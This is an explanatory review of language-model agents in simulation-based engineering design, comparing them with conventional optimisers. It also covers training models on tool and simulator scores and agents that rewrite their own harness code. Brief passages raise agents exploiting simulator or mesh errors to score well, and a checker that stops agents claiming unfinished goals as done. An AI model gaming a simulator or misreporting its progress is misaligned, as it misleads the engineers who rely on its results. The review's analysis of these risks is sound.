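Gradient-based design calculates how the score would respond to a small change in each variable, then moves all the variables at once in the direction that improves it. Without a formula for these derivatives, the optimiser has to estimate them by changing one variable at a time. For the stent's 1,650 values, the first move would require 1,651 two-hour simulations, which would take about four and a half months. An adjoint method obtains all the derivatives with roughly the computation of one extra simulation, but it has to differentiate the whole calculation. Starostina and colleagues say that no ready-made tool does this for a simulation as complicated as the stent's.

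### An energy system for an office building

*AutoEnergyDesign* (Buonanno, Fabozzi and Valenti, 2026) compares agents with conventional optimisers on designing the energy system of an office building in Naples. Each design sets 25 variables, such as whether to install a heat pump and how large to make it. A simulation of one year's operation then gives the total cost over 25 years.

The agents used three Claude models and had 50 simulations per run, while the conventional methods had 300. Each method had ten runs. One of the conventional methods, TPE, is a form of Bayesian optimisation that sorts past designs into better and worse groups and looks for new designs that resemble the better group.

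| Method | Lowest cost found (€ million) | Runs that came within 1% of the best design | Median simulations to get there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random search | 3.756 | 0 of 10 | – |
| TPE | 3.568 | 0 of 10 | – |
| (1+1) evolution strategy | 3.534 | 5 of 10 | 192 |
| Agent, Haiku 5.5 | 3.526 | 10 of 10 | 27.5 |
| Agent, Sonnet 5.5 | 3.526 | 8 of 10 | 20.5 |
| Agent, Opus 5.5 | 3.526 | 10 of 10 | 18 |

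The medians include only runs that came within 1%. Half of the evolution strategy's runs did not, so its median of 192 makes the strategy look better than it was.

The evolution strategy is the best control because it started from the same design as the agent and used the same rule for keeping a change. It also altered one to three variables at a time, as the agent was instructed to do. The two differed mainly in how they chose changes. The agent could, for example, enlarge the solar panels and their inverter together, while the evolution strategy changed variables independently. The agent also received the cost of each technology, whereas the conventional methods received only a score.

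Buonanno and colleagues also took away the file that listed prices and technical data. Opus still found the best design in eight of ten runs, compared with ten of ten with the file, and needed about as many simulations. It could work out most of the missing facts from the simulator's cost breakdown.

Some features of the problem probably helped the agents. More efficient equipment costs nothing extra in this simulator, so the best design sets every efficiency to its maximum. An agent can infer this from the costs, while a conventional optimiser has to find it by trial. An engineer would normally fix those values before starting the optimiser, which would narrow the gap between the two.

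The agents' advantage was more in speed than in quality. Their best design was only about €8,000 cheaper over 25 years than the evolution strategy's best, a difference smaller than the uncertainty in the simulator's assumptions. The speed also mattered little here, because each simulation took seven seconds and skipping 174 of them saved about 20 minutes. A run with Opus cost $1.61 to $2.26 in model calls. Skipping the same number of simulations would matter far more if each took two hours.

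Agents could also get stuck. Two Sonnet runs kept an oversized heat pump because the agent had drawn a conclusion early and never retested it.

### Three roles for the model in redesigning a battery

Letting an agent choose every design is one of several ways to use a language model. In *LLM-Assisted Optimization for Simulation-Based Redesign*, Song, Michalek and McComb (2026) tested three roles for a language model in redesigning an electric car's battery pack. The five design variables were the cathode material, the cathode's thickness and three numbers describing the cell layout. They started from a good design, then changed the requirements in one of four ways: cobalt became more expensive, the space for the pack became narrower, charging had to take half as long, or the pack had to store 130 kWh instead of 84.

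In the warm-start role, the model proposed three initial designs and a conventional optimiser continued from there. In variable fixing, the model chose which variables to keep at their old values, and the optimiser searched the rest. In the ReAct role, the model proposed every design itself after seeing the earlier results. The study comprised 12,400 runs of 20 simulations each, with three sizes of the open-weight model Qwen3.5.

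Runs that used a language model had found a valid design in 39% of cases after four simulations, and conventional runs reached the same rate after 20. But half of the conventional runs started from random designs even though the old design was available. The conventional runs that started from the old design are a fairer baseline. For faster charging, they found a valid design in 35% of cases, compared with 77% for ReAct, 72% for variable fixing and 69% for warm starts.

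Variable fixing worked well there because faster charging required only a thinner cathode. When the model freed only the cathode's material and thickness, 499 of 509 runs found a valid design, compared with 39 of 204 when it left all five variables free. But for the larger battery, variable fixing succeeded in 27% of runs, against 61% for the conventional baseline. The layout had to change, and runs failed whenever the model had fixed a variable that needed to change. A bad warm start is less harmful because the optimiser can still move away from it.

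Model size mattered most in the ReAct role, where the model controls the whole search. The largest model, with 27 billion weights, found a valid design in every run for faster charging and for the larger battery. The smaller models were less reliable. They also used more tokens, because they often proposed designs they had already tried. The median ReAct run took 775,000 tokens with the smallest model and 255,000 with the largest. With variable fixing, the middle-sized model did worse than the smallest in the charging case.

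All the methods did poorly when cobalt became more expensive. The old design was still valid but now cost $107 per kWh, while switching to a cobalt-free cathode could cut the cost to $97. Even with the largest model, ReAct came within 2% of the best design in only 27% of runs. Most searches stayed near the old design, much as the models in Redko and colleagues' experiment stayed near their best trial so far.

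Song and colleagues recommend variable fixing when the new requirement clearly affects one or two variables, and warm starts when an engineer knows only the general direction of the change. They recommend ReAct when continuing to improve a valid design is important and the model calls are affordable.

### When simulations outnumber the variables

Starostina and colleagues ran two smaller problems alongside the stent. In the first, the aim was to lower the highest stress at the edge of a hole in a plate. This example comes with Tosca, the industrial shape optimiser from the stent comparison. Agents could set up to 26 values and test 14 designs.

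Tosca lowered the stress by 36%. Agents with Claude Fable 5.2 lowered it by 46–47%, those with GPT-6 Astra by 40–45%, and those with two open-weight models by 27–40%. Nine of the twelve agent runs beat Tosca. Bayesian optimisation reached 27%, but it could change only the height and width of the hole, so the best it could produce was an ellipse.

The second problem was to optimise a single bend, or crown, of a stent ring, with four variables and 12 simulations. Random search found no valid improvement. Bayesian optimisation lowered the strain by 8.6% to 15.4% over five runs, with a median of 10.2%. The nine agent sessions that used all 12 simulations lowered it by 10.1% to 22.3%. Before running the conventional methods, the researchers had decided to count a model as better if it beat the Bayesian median in at least two of three sessions, and only Kimi K3.1 Pro did.

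The agents' lead on the crown was therefore much less dependable than on the plate. Another ten sessions ended early, mostly because they reached their spending limits, and lowered the strain by at most 6.2%. But the agents still led without the small tolerance that the main results allowed on the design limits. Under that stricter test, the best agent design lowered the strain by 19.3% and the best conventional one by 5.1%.

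### Where conventional methods win

In *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*, Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026) gave each method 24 hours to tune 14 settings for training a small language model, including the learning rates and the model's size. Each trial lasted five minutes, which allowed about 300 trials. The score measured how badly the trained model predicted text, so lower was better.

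The original settings scored about 0.991, where lower is better. TPE reached 0.9768 and CMA-ES reached 0.9785. An agent that used a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model to tune the same settings reached only 0.9904, worse than random search at 0.9873. The agent had settled on a narrow range of settings early. In another method, a language model predicted the scores of possible settings. Its input included earlier failures, but 48% of its trials still ran out of memory, compared with 11% for TPE.

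This is a weaker test of current agents than it seems, because Ferreira and colleagues switched off Qwen's reasoning mode and gave the models no tools for analysing results. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.9770 when they let it edit the training code directly, and its gap to TPE was far smaller than the variation between runs.

Calibration is another task where the agents' advantage may not last. An engineer calibrates a simulator by adjusting its internal settings until its output matches measurements. Starostina and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Ruo-Qian Wang in which a language model using the physical meaning of the settings took a strong early lead. The lead varied widely between runs and was gone by about 15 simulations. The best method used the model's suggestions as a starting point for a conventional optimiser.

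*Large Language Models for Physics Instrument Design* (Zoccheddu, Qasim and colleagues, 2026) also reports a negative result. Reinforcement learning produced better final designs than language models for two simplified particle detectors. The language models proposed sensible layouts, but they relied on software to correct proposals to fit the rules before they reached the simulator. Without this step, the search would have wasted most of its evaluations on invalid designs.

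### Combining the two

Ferreira and colleagues got their best results from a hybrid called Centaur. CMA-ES proposes settings for every trial. In 30% of trials, a language model receives the proposal, the current state of CMA-ES and some earlier results, and can replace the proposed settings. CMA-ES updates on the result either way. In one trial, the model changed a batch size (the number of text samples processed together) from 61 to 64, a power of two that suits the hardware better.

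With the Qwen model, Centaur scored 0.9763, barely better than TPE, but its results varied much less between runs than those of CMA-ES alone. With Opus 4.6 it reached 0.9739. In the one run that the researchers analysed in detail, the model's proposals made up 32% of the trials but only 25% of the improvements. When the Qwen model controlled 80% of trials, the score worsened to 0.9902. Occasional suggestions from the model helped, but the search still needed CMA-ES to keep track of what earlier trials had shown.

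Brunzema and colleagues instead put the agent in charge and gave it a Bayesian optimiser as a tool. The agent can accept, alter or replace the optimiser's next design, and can narrow the search range during a run. This system matched standard Bayesian optimisation when it had no prior knowledge of the problem, and did better when the researchers supplied hints in ordinary language.

A hybrid may also depend less on which model it uses. *Real-to-Sim Calibration of Bosch Etching Simulators with Few-Shot XSEM Data* (2026) fitted a simulator of silicon etching to measurements, with a language model suggesting some candidates. The suggestions improved the fit significantly. Three language models gave final errors of 0.340, 0.344 and 0.401, though the comparison covers only one etching recipe.

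### Why agents do best when simulations are scarce

Starostina and colleagues suggest that agents outperform conventional optimisers when a design has more variables than the budget allows simulations. The table shows the ratio of variables to simulations for each study, using the agent's budget.

| Problem | Variables | Simulations | Variables per simulation | Better method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
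| Stent | about 1,650 | 14 | 118 | Agent |
| Plate | up to 26 | 14 | 1.9 | Agent, in most runs |
| Building | 25 | 50 | 0.5 | Agent |
| Single crown | 4 | 12 | 0.3 | Agent, but not reliably |
| Battery pack | 5 | 20 | 0.25 | Depends on the model's role |
| Language-model training | 14 | about 300 | 0.05 | Conventional or hybrid |

The ratio fits the results at the two extremes of the table but not those in the middle. Agents did well on the building, and often on the battery, even though both had fewer variables than simulations. The simulation budget seems to matter at least as much. The agents' clear wins all came with 50 simulations or fewer, when a conventional optimiser has too few scores to learn much from. Prior knowledge helps most at that stage, and its advantage shrinks with each further simulation. These problems differ in many other ways, so the pattern is only a rough guide.

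Detailed feedback can also extend an agent's lead, because it supplies information that a single score leaves out. Li and Li (2026), in *LLM-Guided Heuristic Design from Simulation Traces*, tested this on a simulated factory where automated vehicles carry parts between machines. Their agents rewrote the rules for sending out and charging the vehicles after reading a log of events from the simulation's worst run. In the best of five optimisation runs, the factory's score rose from 62.5 to 78.6 out of 100. The final rules beat every conventional method on all 100 test cases. The final scores fell when the agents could not see the logs.

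But more information doesn't always help. Song and colleagues added an explanation of battery engineering to the model's instructions and found no clear difference in the results. The model may have already learned most of it in training, whereas the factory log contained facts that no model could have learned that way.

### What the comparisons leave untested

None of the design studies built a physical prototype. The researchers judged every design by simulation, so an agent's lead shows only that its design scored better in the simulator. The check of a stent design in a more detailed model is only a partial exception.

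The researchers also gave every method a working simulation. No study compared how agents and conventional optimisers behave when the set-up is wrong, but the plate example provides some evidence, though weak. Tosca's best design had a peak stress of 95.5 megapascals on the coarse mesh that came with the example, but 109.4 on a finer one. Tosca had created a sharp step in the edge of the hole that the coarse mesh couldn't represent properly. The coarse mesh also understated the stress by 4–10% in designs by agents that worked on it. An agent that reads detailed results might notice such an error, but it might also exploit it.

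Stronger conventional methods might also narrow the gap. Nobody has given a conventional optimiser the few values that suffice to describe most of the agent's stent designs. Nobody has tried Bayesian optimisation that models the strain in each crown of the stent instead of only the overall score. Both tests would help to separate the benefit of choosing good variables from the benefit of searching them well.

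## Can tool results train the model?

The stent agent simulated 14 of its own designs, but none of the results changed the model's weights. An agent that started on another stent would have to learn the same lessons again. Developers can avoid this by training the model on scored attempts. They have the model attempt a task many times, run each attempt with the relevant tool and score the result. They then either train the model to imitate the successful attempts or use reinforcement learning, which can also learn from the failures. Both methods have greatly improved small models on narrow tasks where scoring takes little compute.

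### Toolformer and STaR

*Toolformer* (Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues, 2023) trained GPT-J, a language model with 6.7 billion weights, on the results of its own tool calls. Given a few examples of how to use each tool, the model inserted possible calls into ordinary web text. For instance, one sentence reported that 400 of 1,400 participants, or 29%, passed a test. A calculator call for 400 / 1400, placed just before "29%", returns 0.29.

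Schick and colleagues then checked whether each result helped the model predict the words that came next. Let L⁺ be the model's prediction error when it sees the call and its result. Let L⁻ be its error without the result, whether or not it sees the call, taking the lower of the two. They kept a call only if

L⁻ − L⁺ ≥ τ

where τ is a threshold they chose for each tool. The original text acts as the verifier, so nobody has to label which calls are useful. The last step was to train GPT-J on the text with the surviving calls in place.

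In one group of tests, Toolformer had to complete statements that were missing a fact. It beat the best comparison model of its own size by 5.2 to 18.6 percentage points on three test sets, and it also beat GPT-3, which is about 25 times larger. It called a question-answering tool in 98.1% of cases. With its tools switched off, it did about as well as the other versions of GPT-J, so it had learned to use the tool but hadn't learned the facts. To stop the model from calling tools endlessly, Schick and colleagues allowed only one call per input during testing, so training on tool results doesn't require an agent loop.

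*STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) had already applied a similar method to reasoning. GPT-J wrote out its reasoning for each question in a training set before answering. The researchers kept the reasoning that led to correct answers, trained the original model on it, and repeated the process with the improved model. Accuracy reached 72.5% on multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. The same model trained to answer directly scored 12.5 percentage points lower, and a model 30 times larger scored 73.0%.

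Progress stopped when the model could solve no new questions, because a failed question added nothing to the training data. To get around this, Zelikman and colleagues gave the model the correct answer as a hint and asked it to reason towards that answer. They then removed the hint from the training example. The filter checks only the final answer, so it also keeps faulty reasoning that happens to reach the right one.

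Zelikman and colleagues point out that STaR is close to a simple form of reinforcement learning. The reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so wrong attempts have no effect on the weights. Newer methods also make the model less likely to repeat its worse attempts.

### How GRPO compares attempts

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which later studies have used to train models on engineering tasks. The model makes a group of attempts at the same task, and a verifier gives each one a reward r. The algorithm then calculates an advantage A for each attempt:

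Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose a model proposes four designs and a simulator gives them rewards of 0, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9. The mean is 0.4 and the standard deviation is 0.339.

| Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.4 | −1.18 |
| 0.2 | −0.2 | −0.59 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.29 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.47 |

Training makes the tokens in the last two designs more likely and those in the first two less likely. The best design has five times as much influence as the one that scored 0.5. If the developers had instead trained the model to imitate every design that scored at least 0.5, those two would have counted equally and the others not at all. GRPO also limits how much one batch of attempts can change the probability of any token.

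An older method, PPO, needs a second model to estimate how well an attempt should score. GRPO uses the group's average instead, which saves memory. But the average is a reliable estimate only if the group is large enough, so GRPO often needs far more attempts per task, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025).

Dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale of the rewards, so rewards of 0, 0.02, 0.05 and 0.09 would give the same advantages as those in the table. If the scores of four stent designs differed only because of noise, the algorithm would still push the model towards whichever design scored highest by chance.

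When all the rewards in a group are equal, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that group. This happens often with pass-or-fail scores. If a model has a 5% chance of solving a task, 66% of groups of eight attempts will contain no success. When Liu, Qian and colleagues trained small models to call tools, up to 80% of tasks provided no learning signal, often because the model already got every attempt right (*On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training*, 2026). Such tasks usually stayed solved, so the researchers saved time by skipping them for the next pass or two through the data.

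### A small model learns to design rockets

*LLMs for Engineering* (Simonds, 2025) compared several ways of using a simulator to design amateur rockets. Each design specified a commercial motor, the dimensions and materials of the body, nose and fins, the parachutes, and the launch angle. The simulator, RocketPy, has predicted the peak altitude of real flights to within 2%.

The first task was to reach an altitude of 3,048 metres (10,000 feet). Altitude accuracy made up half the score, and the rest depended on cost, landing speed, sideways drift and whether the rocket stayed intact. The second task was to land near a point about 5.65 km from the launch site, with landing accuracy worth three quarters of the score. Each task was scored out of 100.

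General-purpose models tried each task in three ways: a single attempt, the best of ten independent attempts, and repeated attempts in which they revised their designs after seeing all their earlier results. A person with several years' experience in university rocketry competitions also had ten attempts, with the same feedback. Simonds then used GRPO to train Qwen2.5 7B, a much smaller model, on the simulator's scores. The table gives the best general-purpose model's score for each method.

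| Method | Altitude task | Landing task |
|---|---|---|
| Single attempt, average | 62.1 (Claude 3.7) | 31.2 (o1) |
| Best of ten attempts | 69.7 (Claude 3.7) | 60.1 (o1) |
| Repeated revision, best score | 75.7 (Claude 3.7) | 71.8 (o1) |
| Human expert, best score | 76.6 | 91.6 |
| Trained 7B model, best score | 80.0 | 95.6 |

Simonds concludes from the second and third rows that the models learned from feedback. But the comparison gives revision an advantage, because its scores on the landing task come from the best of three runs and Claude's 75.7 on the altitude task took up to 30 rounds, while best-of-ten selected from only ten designs.

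The trained model had a much larger advantage in the number of simulations. Training took 50 steps of 64 designs for the altitude task, or 3,200 designs, and 84 steps for the landing task, or 5,376. The scores of 80.0 and 95.6 are the best from all those designs, whereas the expert had ten tries. But the model's typical designs were also good by the end of training. The average reward rose from 0.02 to about 0.94 on the landing task, above the expert's best score. On the altitude task it rose from 0.19 to 0.76, about level with the expert's best.

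The study doesn't show that the small model became a better rocket designer in general. Simonds trained and scored it on the same tasks and did not report results for a new target or different wind. Training may have worked mainly as a long search for one good rocket, with the weights storing the progress. A conventional optimiser might also have done well with 3,200 simulations, but Simonds didn't test one.

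The comparison models, which also included GPT-4o and DeepSeek v3, are old. Claude 3.7 and o1 stopped improving below the expert's level on the altitude task even with 30 rounds, but a current agent with analysis tools, like the one that redesigned the stent, might reach it. The least dated result is that a weak model improved greatly from simulator scores alone, with only one sample design in the prompt to imitate.

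### Learning to write equation solvers

In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Physics*, Cai, Utkarsh and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model that has learned from many problems can handle new ones. They trained models to write programs that solve eight families of partial differential equations, which describe how quantities such as temperature or water depth vary across space and time. Engineers usually solve these equations with specialised programs of this kind, called solvers.

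Training began with supervised examples. The researchers collected 71 standard solution methods and trained the models to reproduce solvers from this collection. Reinforcement learning followed, on 512 problems. For each problem the model wrote eight solvers, and a program ran them on cases the model hadn't seen and gave each a reward of

R = V × exp(−e / 0.05) × exp(−d / 2)

V is 1 if the solver runs and returns finite numbers in the right format, and 0 otherwise. The error e measures how far its answer is from a trusted solution. The last factor lowers the reward if the answer fits the equation much better or worse than the trusted solution does, and d measures that difference. When d is zero, a working solver gets a reward of 0.82 with a 1% error, 0.37 with a 5% error and 0.02 with a 20% error. A test that checked only whether the code ran would give all three the same score.

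Cai and colleagues counted a solver as successful if its error was at most 1%. They report pass@1, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, and pass@8, the chance that at least one of eight attempts does. On the eight families used in training, the 7B model's pass@1 rose from 0.00 to 0.68. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a much larger general-purpose model from 2025, scored 0.24, but it had no extra training and couldn't run the solvers it wrote. An agent that could test its code would probably have done better.

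The rise to 0.68 combines the effects of the examples and reinforcement learning. Results on ten equations used in neither stage show each effect separately.

| Stage | 7B, pass@1 | 7B, pass@8 | 14B, pass@1 | 14B, pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.40 |
| After examples | 0.04 | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.60 |
| After reinforcement learning | 0.11 | 0.57 | 0.21 | 0.50 |

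Reinforcement learning roughly doubled the 7B model's success on new equations, but about nine in ten single attempts still failed. Results also varied by equation. For the heat equation, a simpler relative of one used in training, pass@8 rose from 0 to 1. For the KdV equation, which describes waves in shallow water, the original 7B model's pass@8 of 0.56 fell to 0 after the supervised examples and stayed there. With the 14B model, reinforcement learning made single attempts more reliable but lowered pass@8, perhaps because the model came to use fewer methods.

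The researchers trained another 7B model using V alone to test whether the graded reward helped. On the familiar equations, its pass@1 was 0.58, compared with 0.71 for a model whose reward also included the error e. On the new equations, the figures were 0.03 and 0.10. Cai and colleagues present this as an advantage of graded rewards over pass-or-fail ones, but V doesn't check accuracy, so part of the gain may come from rewarding correct answers. A fairer control would give a reward of 1 to any solver with an error below 1% and 0 to the rest.

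### What the examples and the rewards each contribute

In *PhyCAD*, Cui, Zheng and colleagues (2026) separate the two stages more clearly. They trained models to write programs that build solid parts in CAD software. Each part had to fit within a range of sizes and meet limits on mass, stress and how far it moved under load. A finite-element simulation checked the results. On 3,373 test tasks, Qwen3-4B met every requirement 0.7% of the time before training, 36.6% after supervised training on 11,024 examples, and 55.7% after reinforcement learning.

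The examples therefore accounted for about two thirds of the gain. They taught the model to produce a valid solid in 94% of cases, up from 19%. Reinforcement learning then improved the parts themselves, using tasks that came with simulated scores but no example solutions. Without good examples, most early attempts would have failed before reaching the simulation, and the model would have learned little from it.

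Claude Opus 5 met all the requirements in 7.3% of tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol in 15.5%. As in Cai and colleagues' study, the larger models answered directly and could not revise their work after a simulation. The comparison shows how much specialised training can improve one-shot answers, but not that a specialised small model beats an agent loop.

How Cui and colleagues combined the scores mattered as much as the choice to use reinforcement learning. With a smaller model, Qwen2.5-3B, training on the examples alone produced fully acceptable parts in 21.8% of tasks. Reinforcement learning with a reward that didn't rank the requirements lowered this to 18.8%, although more of the programs produced valid solids. Under such a reward, a good score on one limit can offset a violation of another.

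Their solution was to sort attempts into four levels. An attempt gets 0 if it doesn't produce a valid solid, 1 if the solid has the wrong geometry, 2 if it fails a physical requirement and 3 if it passes everything. The advantage is the attempt's level minus the group's average level, plus a bonus or penalty for its rank among attempts at the same level. The bonus or penalty is at most 0.25, so an attempt's advantage is always at least 0.5 higher than that of any attempt at a lower level in the group. With this system, the same model met all the requirements in 39.5% of tasks.

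*Compositional Machine Design as Program Synthesis with LLMs* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-14B to build vehicles and catapults in a simulator based on the game *Besiege*. The model first trained on 9,982 machines designed by Gemini 2.5 Pro, then through reinforcement learning with rewards such as how far a vehicle travelled or a catapult threw a boulder. Reinforcement learning worked better after training on these examples than without it, and it improved the best machine the model found within a fixed number of attempts. Its effect on the average machine depended on the task.

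Most of the improvement came from adjusting the positions and angles of parts in designs the model already tended to produce. As the scores rose, the model's outputs became less varied, and it rarely found a different kind of machine. This is consistent with the fall in pass@8 for Cai and colleagues' largest model. It suggests that training on simulator scores may refine known approaches more readily than it produces new ones.

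### Which steps deserve the credit?

In the rocket, solver, CAD and machine studies, the model wrote one complete answer and received one score. An agent's score may depend on dozens of tool calls, but the standard GRPO formula, described in *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), gives every token in a trajectory the same advantage. Training therefore encourages wasted steps in a successful run and discourages useful steps in a failed one. Working out which actions caused the result is called credit assignment.

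The smaller a step's effect, the more runs this takes. Suppose half of all runs succeed, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, so the advantages are +1 and −1. If runs that include a certain step succeed 60% of the time, their average advantage is

0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−1) = 0.2

A useless step would average zero. The random error in an average over n runs is about 1/√n, so the error takes about 25 runs to shrink to 0.2, the size of the effect. If the step raises success only from 50% to 51%, its average advantage is 0.02, and the error takes about 2,500 runs to shrink to that size. Most single steps in a long run probably make only a small difference.

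Scoring each step separately avoids the problem but requires a way to judge the steps. Liu and colleagues did this for conversations with several rounds of tool calls. The model received the conversation so far, wrote several possible next responses and got a reward for each. Such training depends on good records of what the right response would have been. In a separate test, Qwen3-4B scored 22.7% on tasks with several rounds before training. Its score fell to 15.9% after training on 700 conversations with several rounds, but only to 20.2% after training on 700 single-round examples. Liu and colleagues suspect that mistakes had accumulated in the longer records, so an early response labelled correct could cause problems later. They trained each version only once, so this is weak evidence about longer records in general.

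Training can also teach an agent to use simulation results during a run. In COSMO-Agent, a 2026 system described by Cui and colleagues, a model learned through reinforcement learning to change a part's shape and material in response to simulations. This comes closer to improving an agent loop than training a model to give a better first answer does.

### What leading developers disclose

Leading developers also train models on tool use, but their public accounts give much less detail than the studies of small models. Anthropic says it optimised Claude on thousands of successful tool-using runs, which could mean imitation, as in STaR, or reinforcement learning that rewards success. DeepSeek has used GRPO in several models, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Cai and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from 2025, got its rewards from fixed rules that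 checked the accuracy and format of its answers.

Several members of Liu's team work at Amazon, which develops its own models, but their training experiments used open-weight models with 3 and 4 billion weights, so the results aren't evidence of how Amazon trains its products. None of the engineering studies trained a model with more than 14 billion weights. These studies show that tool results can train a model, but not how much of a leading agent's skill in 2026 comes from such training, or which mix of examples and rewards its developers used.

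### Why slow simulations limit training

The rocket model's 50 training steps with 64 designs each required 3,200 simulations. If each took two hours, like the stent's, training would need

50 × 64 × 2 = 6,400 solver-hours

That is almost nine months on one processor core. Running 64 simulations at once would cut it to 100 hours plus the time to update the model, but the stent researchers could rarely run even two at once because their software licences were shared. For the Naples office building, 3,200 runs of the seven-second simulation would take just over six hours on one core.

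Rocket training was also small by the standards of these studies. Cai and colleagues' models each wrote about 200,000 solvers during reinforcement learning. If each test took two hours, scoring one model's solvers would take about 47 years on one core. Their training took one to two days on eight graphics chips because the solvers ran quickly.

In Liu and colleagues' work, updating the model took three to five times as much computation as generating the attempts. With a two-hour simulator, the simulations would probably take most of the computation instead, so it would be more important to avoid groups of attempts that all receive the same score.

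An agent loop is therefore more practical for a single part. Training needs 3,200 simulations, enough for about 229 stent projects at 14 simulations each. Training could still be worthwhile for a company that designs hundreds of similar parts, if what the model learns from one part applies to the others.

Engineers could reduce the computation by training the model on a simplified version of the part and using the detailed simulation only to check the best designs. But the model would then learn whatever scores well in the simplified version, including designs that score well only because of its errors. One of the stent agent's designs kept little more than half its improvement in a more detailed simulation, and thousands of training attempts would give a model many more chances to exploit such a difference.

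## Can agents improve their own code and training?

In the studies that trained models on simulator scores, researchers wrote the training method and the model supplied the attempts. Agents now do more of the researchers' work. They rewrite the programs that run them, speed up the computing that new models depend on, and train other models. But each system can change only some of its parts, and people still set the rest.

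### What an agent can change

*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a pair (θ, Σ), where θ is the model's weights and Σ is everything around the model, including the harness, the instructions and any stored memory. Self-improvement replaces one or both with a new version. Changes to Σ are usually faster and easier to undo than changes to the weights, but changes to the weights can help across many tasks.

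A finer division shows how far a system's self-improvement goes. The table applies it to the agent that redesigned the stent.

| What changes | Example for the stent agent |
|---|---|
| The product | A new crown shape |
| Memory and instructions | A saved note that longer legs reduce shortening |
| The harness's code | A new tool that ranks crowns by strain |
| The weights | Training on the scores of past designs |
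| The improvement procedure | A new rule for choosing which past version to build on |

The stent agent changed only the product. Changes to its memory, code or weights could improve its later work. They could also make it better at improving itself, but only if the same agent carried out the improvements.

Memory and instructions are the easiest parts of an agent to change because they are text, and the agent can use them on its next task. *Recursa* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which one model plays two roles. As a solver, it attempts tasks. As a learner, it studies the failed attempts, edits the solver's instructions and written skills, and reruns the affected tasks along with some that had already passed. It keeps an edit only if it fixes failures without causing new ones. On legal tasks that the learner had not seen, the share that passed every check rose from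 30% to 55% with one model and from 35% to 46% with another.

The learner also saves notes on types of failure and how to handle them, and these notes guide its later edits. Recursa therefore changes a small part of its improvement procedure, while the weights, the harness and the overall learning routine stay fixed.

### From the Gödel machine to the Darwin Gödel Machine

The idea of a program that rewrites its own code is older than language models. In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, one of Ren's co-authors, proposed the Gödel machine, which changes its own code only after finding a mathematical proof that the change will raise its expected utility. Expected utility is a measure of how well the machine can expect to achieve its goal. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), no one could build a workable version until powerful language-model agents appeared.

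Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, argue that such proofs are impossible in practice without restrictive assumptions. A tool for running tests, for example, may help an agent in one setting and confuse it in another. Their system replaces the proof with a trial. It started with a single coding agent that had only a shell and a basic file editor, and it created one new agent in each of 80 rounds. A round works as follows:

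1. A program picks a parent from the archive, which holds every working agent so far. It favours agents with high scores and few offspring, but any agent can be picked.
2. The parent studies the logs of its own benchmark runs and proposes one new feature.
3. The parent adds the feature to its own code, which creates a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts ten benchmark tasks, and usually more if it can still edit code. It then joins the archive, even if its score is low.

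The agents' weights, the benchmark, and the rules for choosing parents and deciding which agents to keep all stayed fixed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote all the changes.

On tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the score rose from 20.0% for the original agent to 50.0% for the best one. On Polyglot, a set of programming tasks in several languages, it rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 tasks used during the search, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. The lower final score on the full benchmark shows a drawback of replacing proof with testing. A search that picks the best of many agents on a small set of tasks favors agents that did well partly by luck, so the chosen agent's score will usually fall on a larger set.

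Most of the improvement was still real. The best agent from the SWE-bench run scored 28.9% on Polyglot, which was not used in its development. When Zhang and colleagues switched that agent's model to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it solved 59.5% of the SWE-bench tasks, compared with 19.0% for the original agent with the same model. The search had therefore found features that also helped with a different model and different tasks.

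Human developers already used many of those features. The agents learned to view a few lines of a file at a time and to replace a specific piece of text instead of rewriting the whole file. They also learned to make several attempts at a task and have a model choose the best (best-of-N sampling). Part of the gain therefore came from using more computation on each task.

### Did self-improvement help the search?

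Zhang and colleagues tested two versions of the system, each with one part removed, to see what that part contributed. In one, the original agent wrote every change, so later agents could get better at solving tasks but could not make further changes themselves. Scores rose early but soon levelled off. The other version kept no archive and always modified its latest working version, so a bad change made later improvements harder. The full system did better than both on both benchmarks.

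The archive helped because progress wasn't steady. The best SWE-bench agent descended from two agents that had scored lower than their parents. A system that kept only improvements would have discarded them.

*The Darwin Gödel Machine*, by Sakana AI, one of the organisations behind the work, says that better coding scores mean the system has also become better at improving itself. The ablation supports this to some extent, because improved agents wrote more useful changes than the original agent did. But a benchmark score measures that skill only indirectly. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) describes a later system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, whose developers found that an agent's current score doesn't always match its potential for further improvement. Their system judges an agent partly by how well its descendants do.

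One run of the search on SWE-bench also took about two weeks, and the agent it produced still fell short of the best closed systems of the time. The same search would probably add less to a current coding agent on these benchmarks, because the original starting agent was simple and left plenty of room for improvement, and published scores for later Claude models vary much less between harnesses.

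### Harness rewriting in 2026

Newer systems still make gains on long tasks. *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents Recuris, which rewrites the part of its harness that handles memory. During a task, this part keeps a list of goals, each marked as pending, done or blocked. It also supplies written skills when the agent is likely to need them, such as just before a tool call that would change a customer's order. A goal counts as done only when a checker finds evidence in a tool's result, so the agent can't complete a goal just by claiming success.

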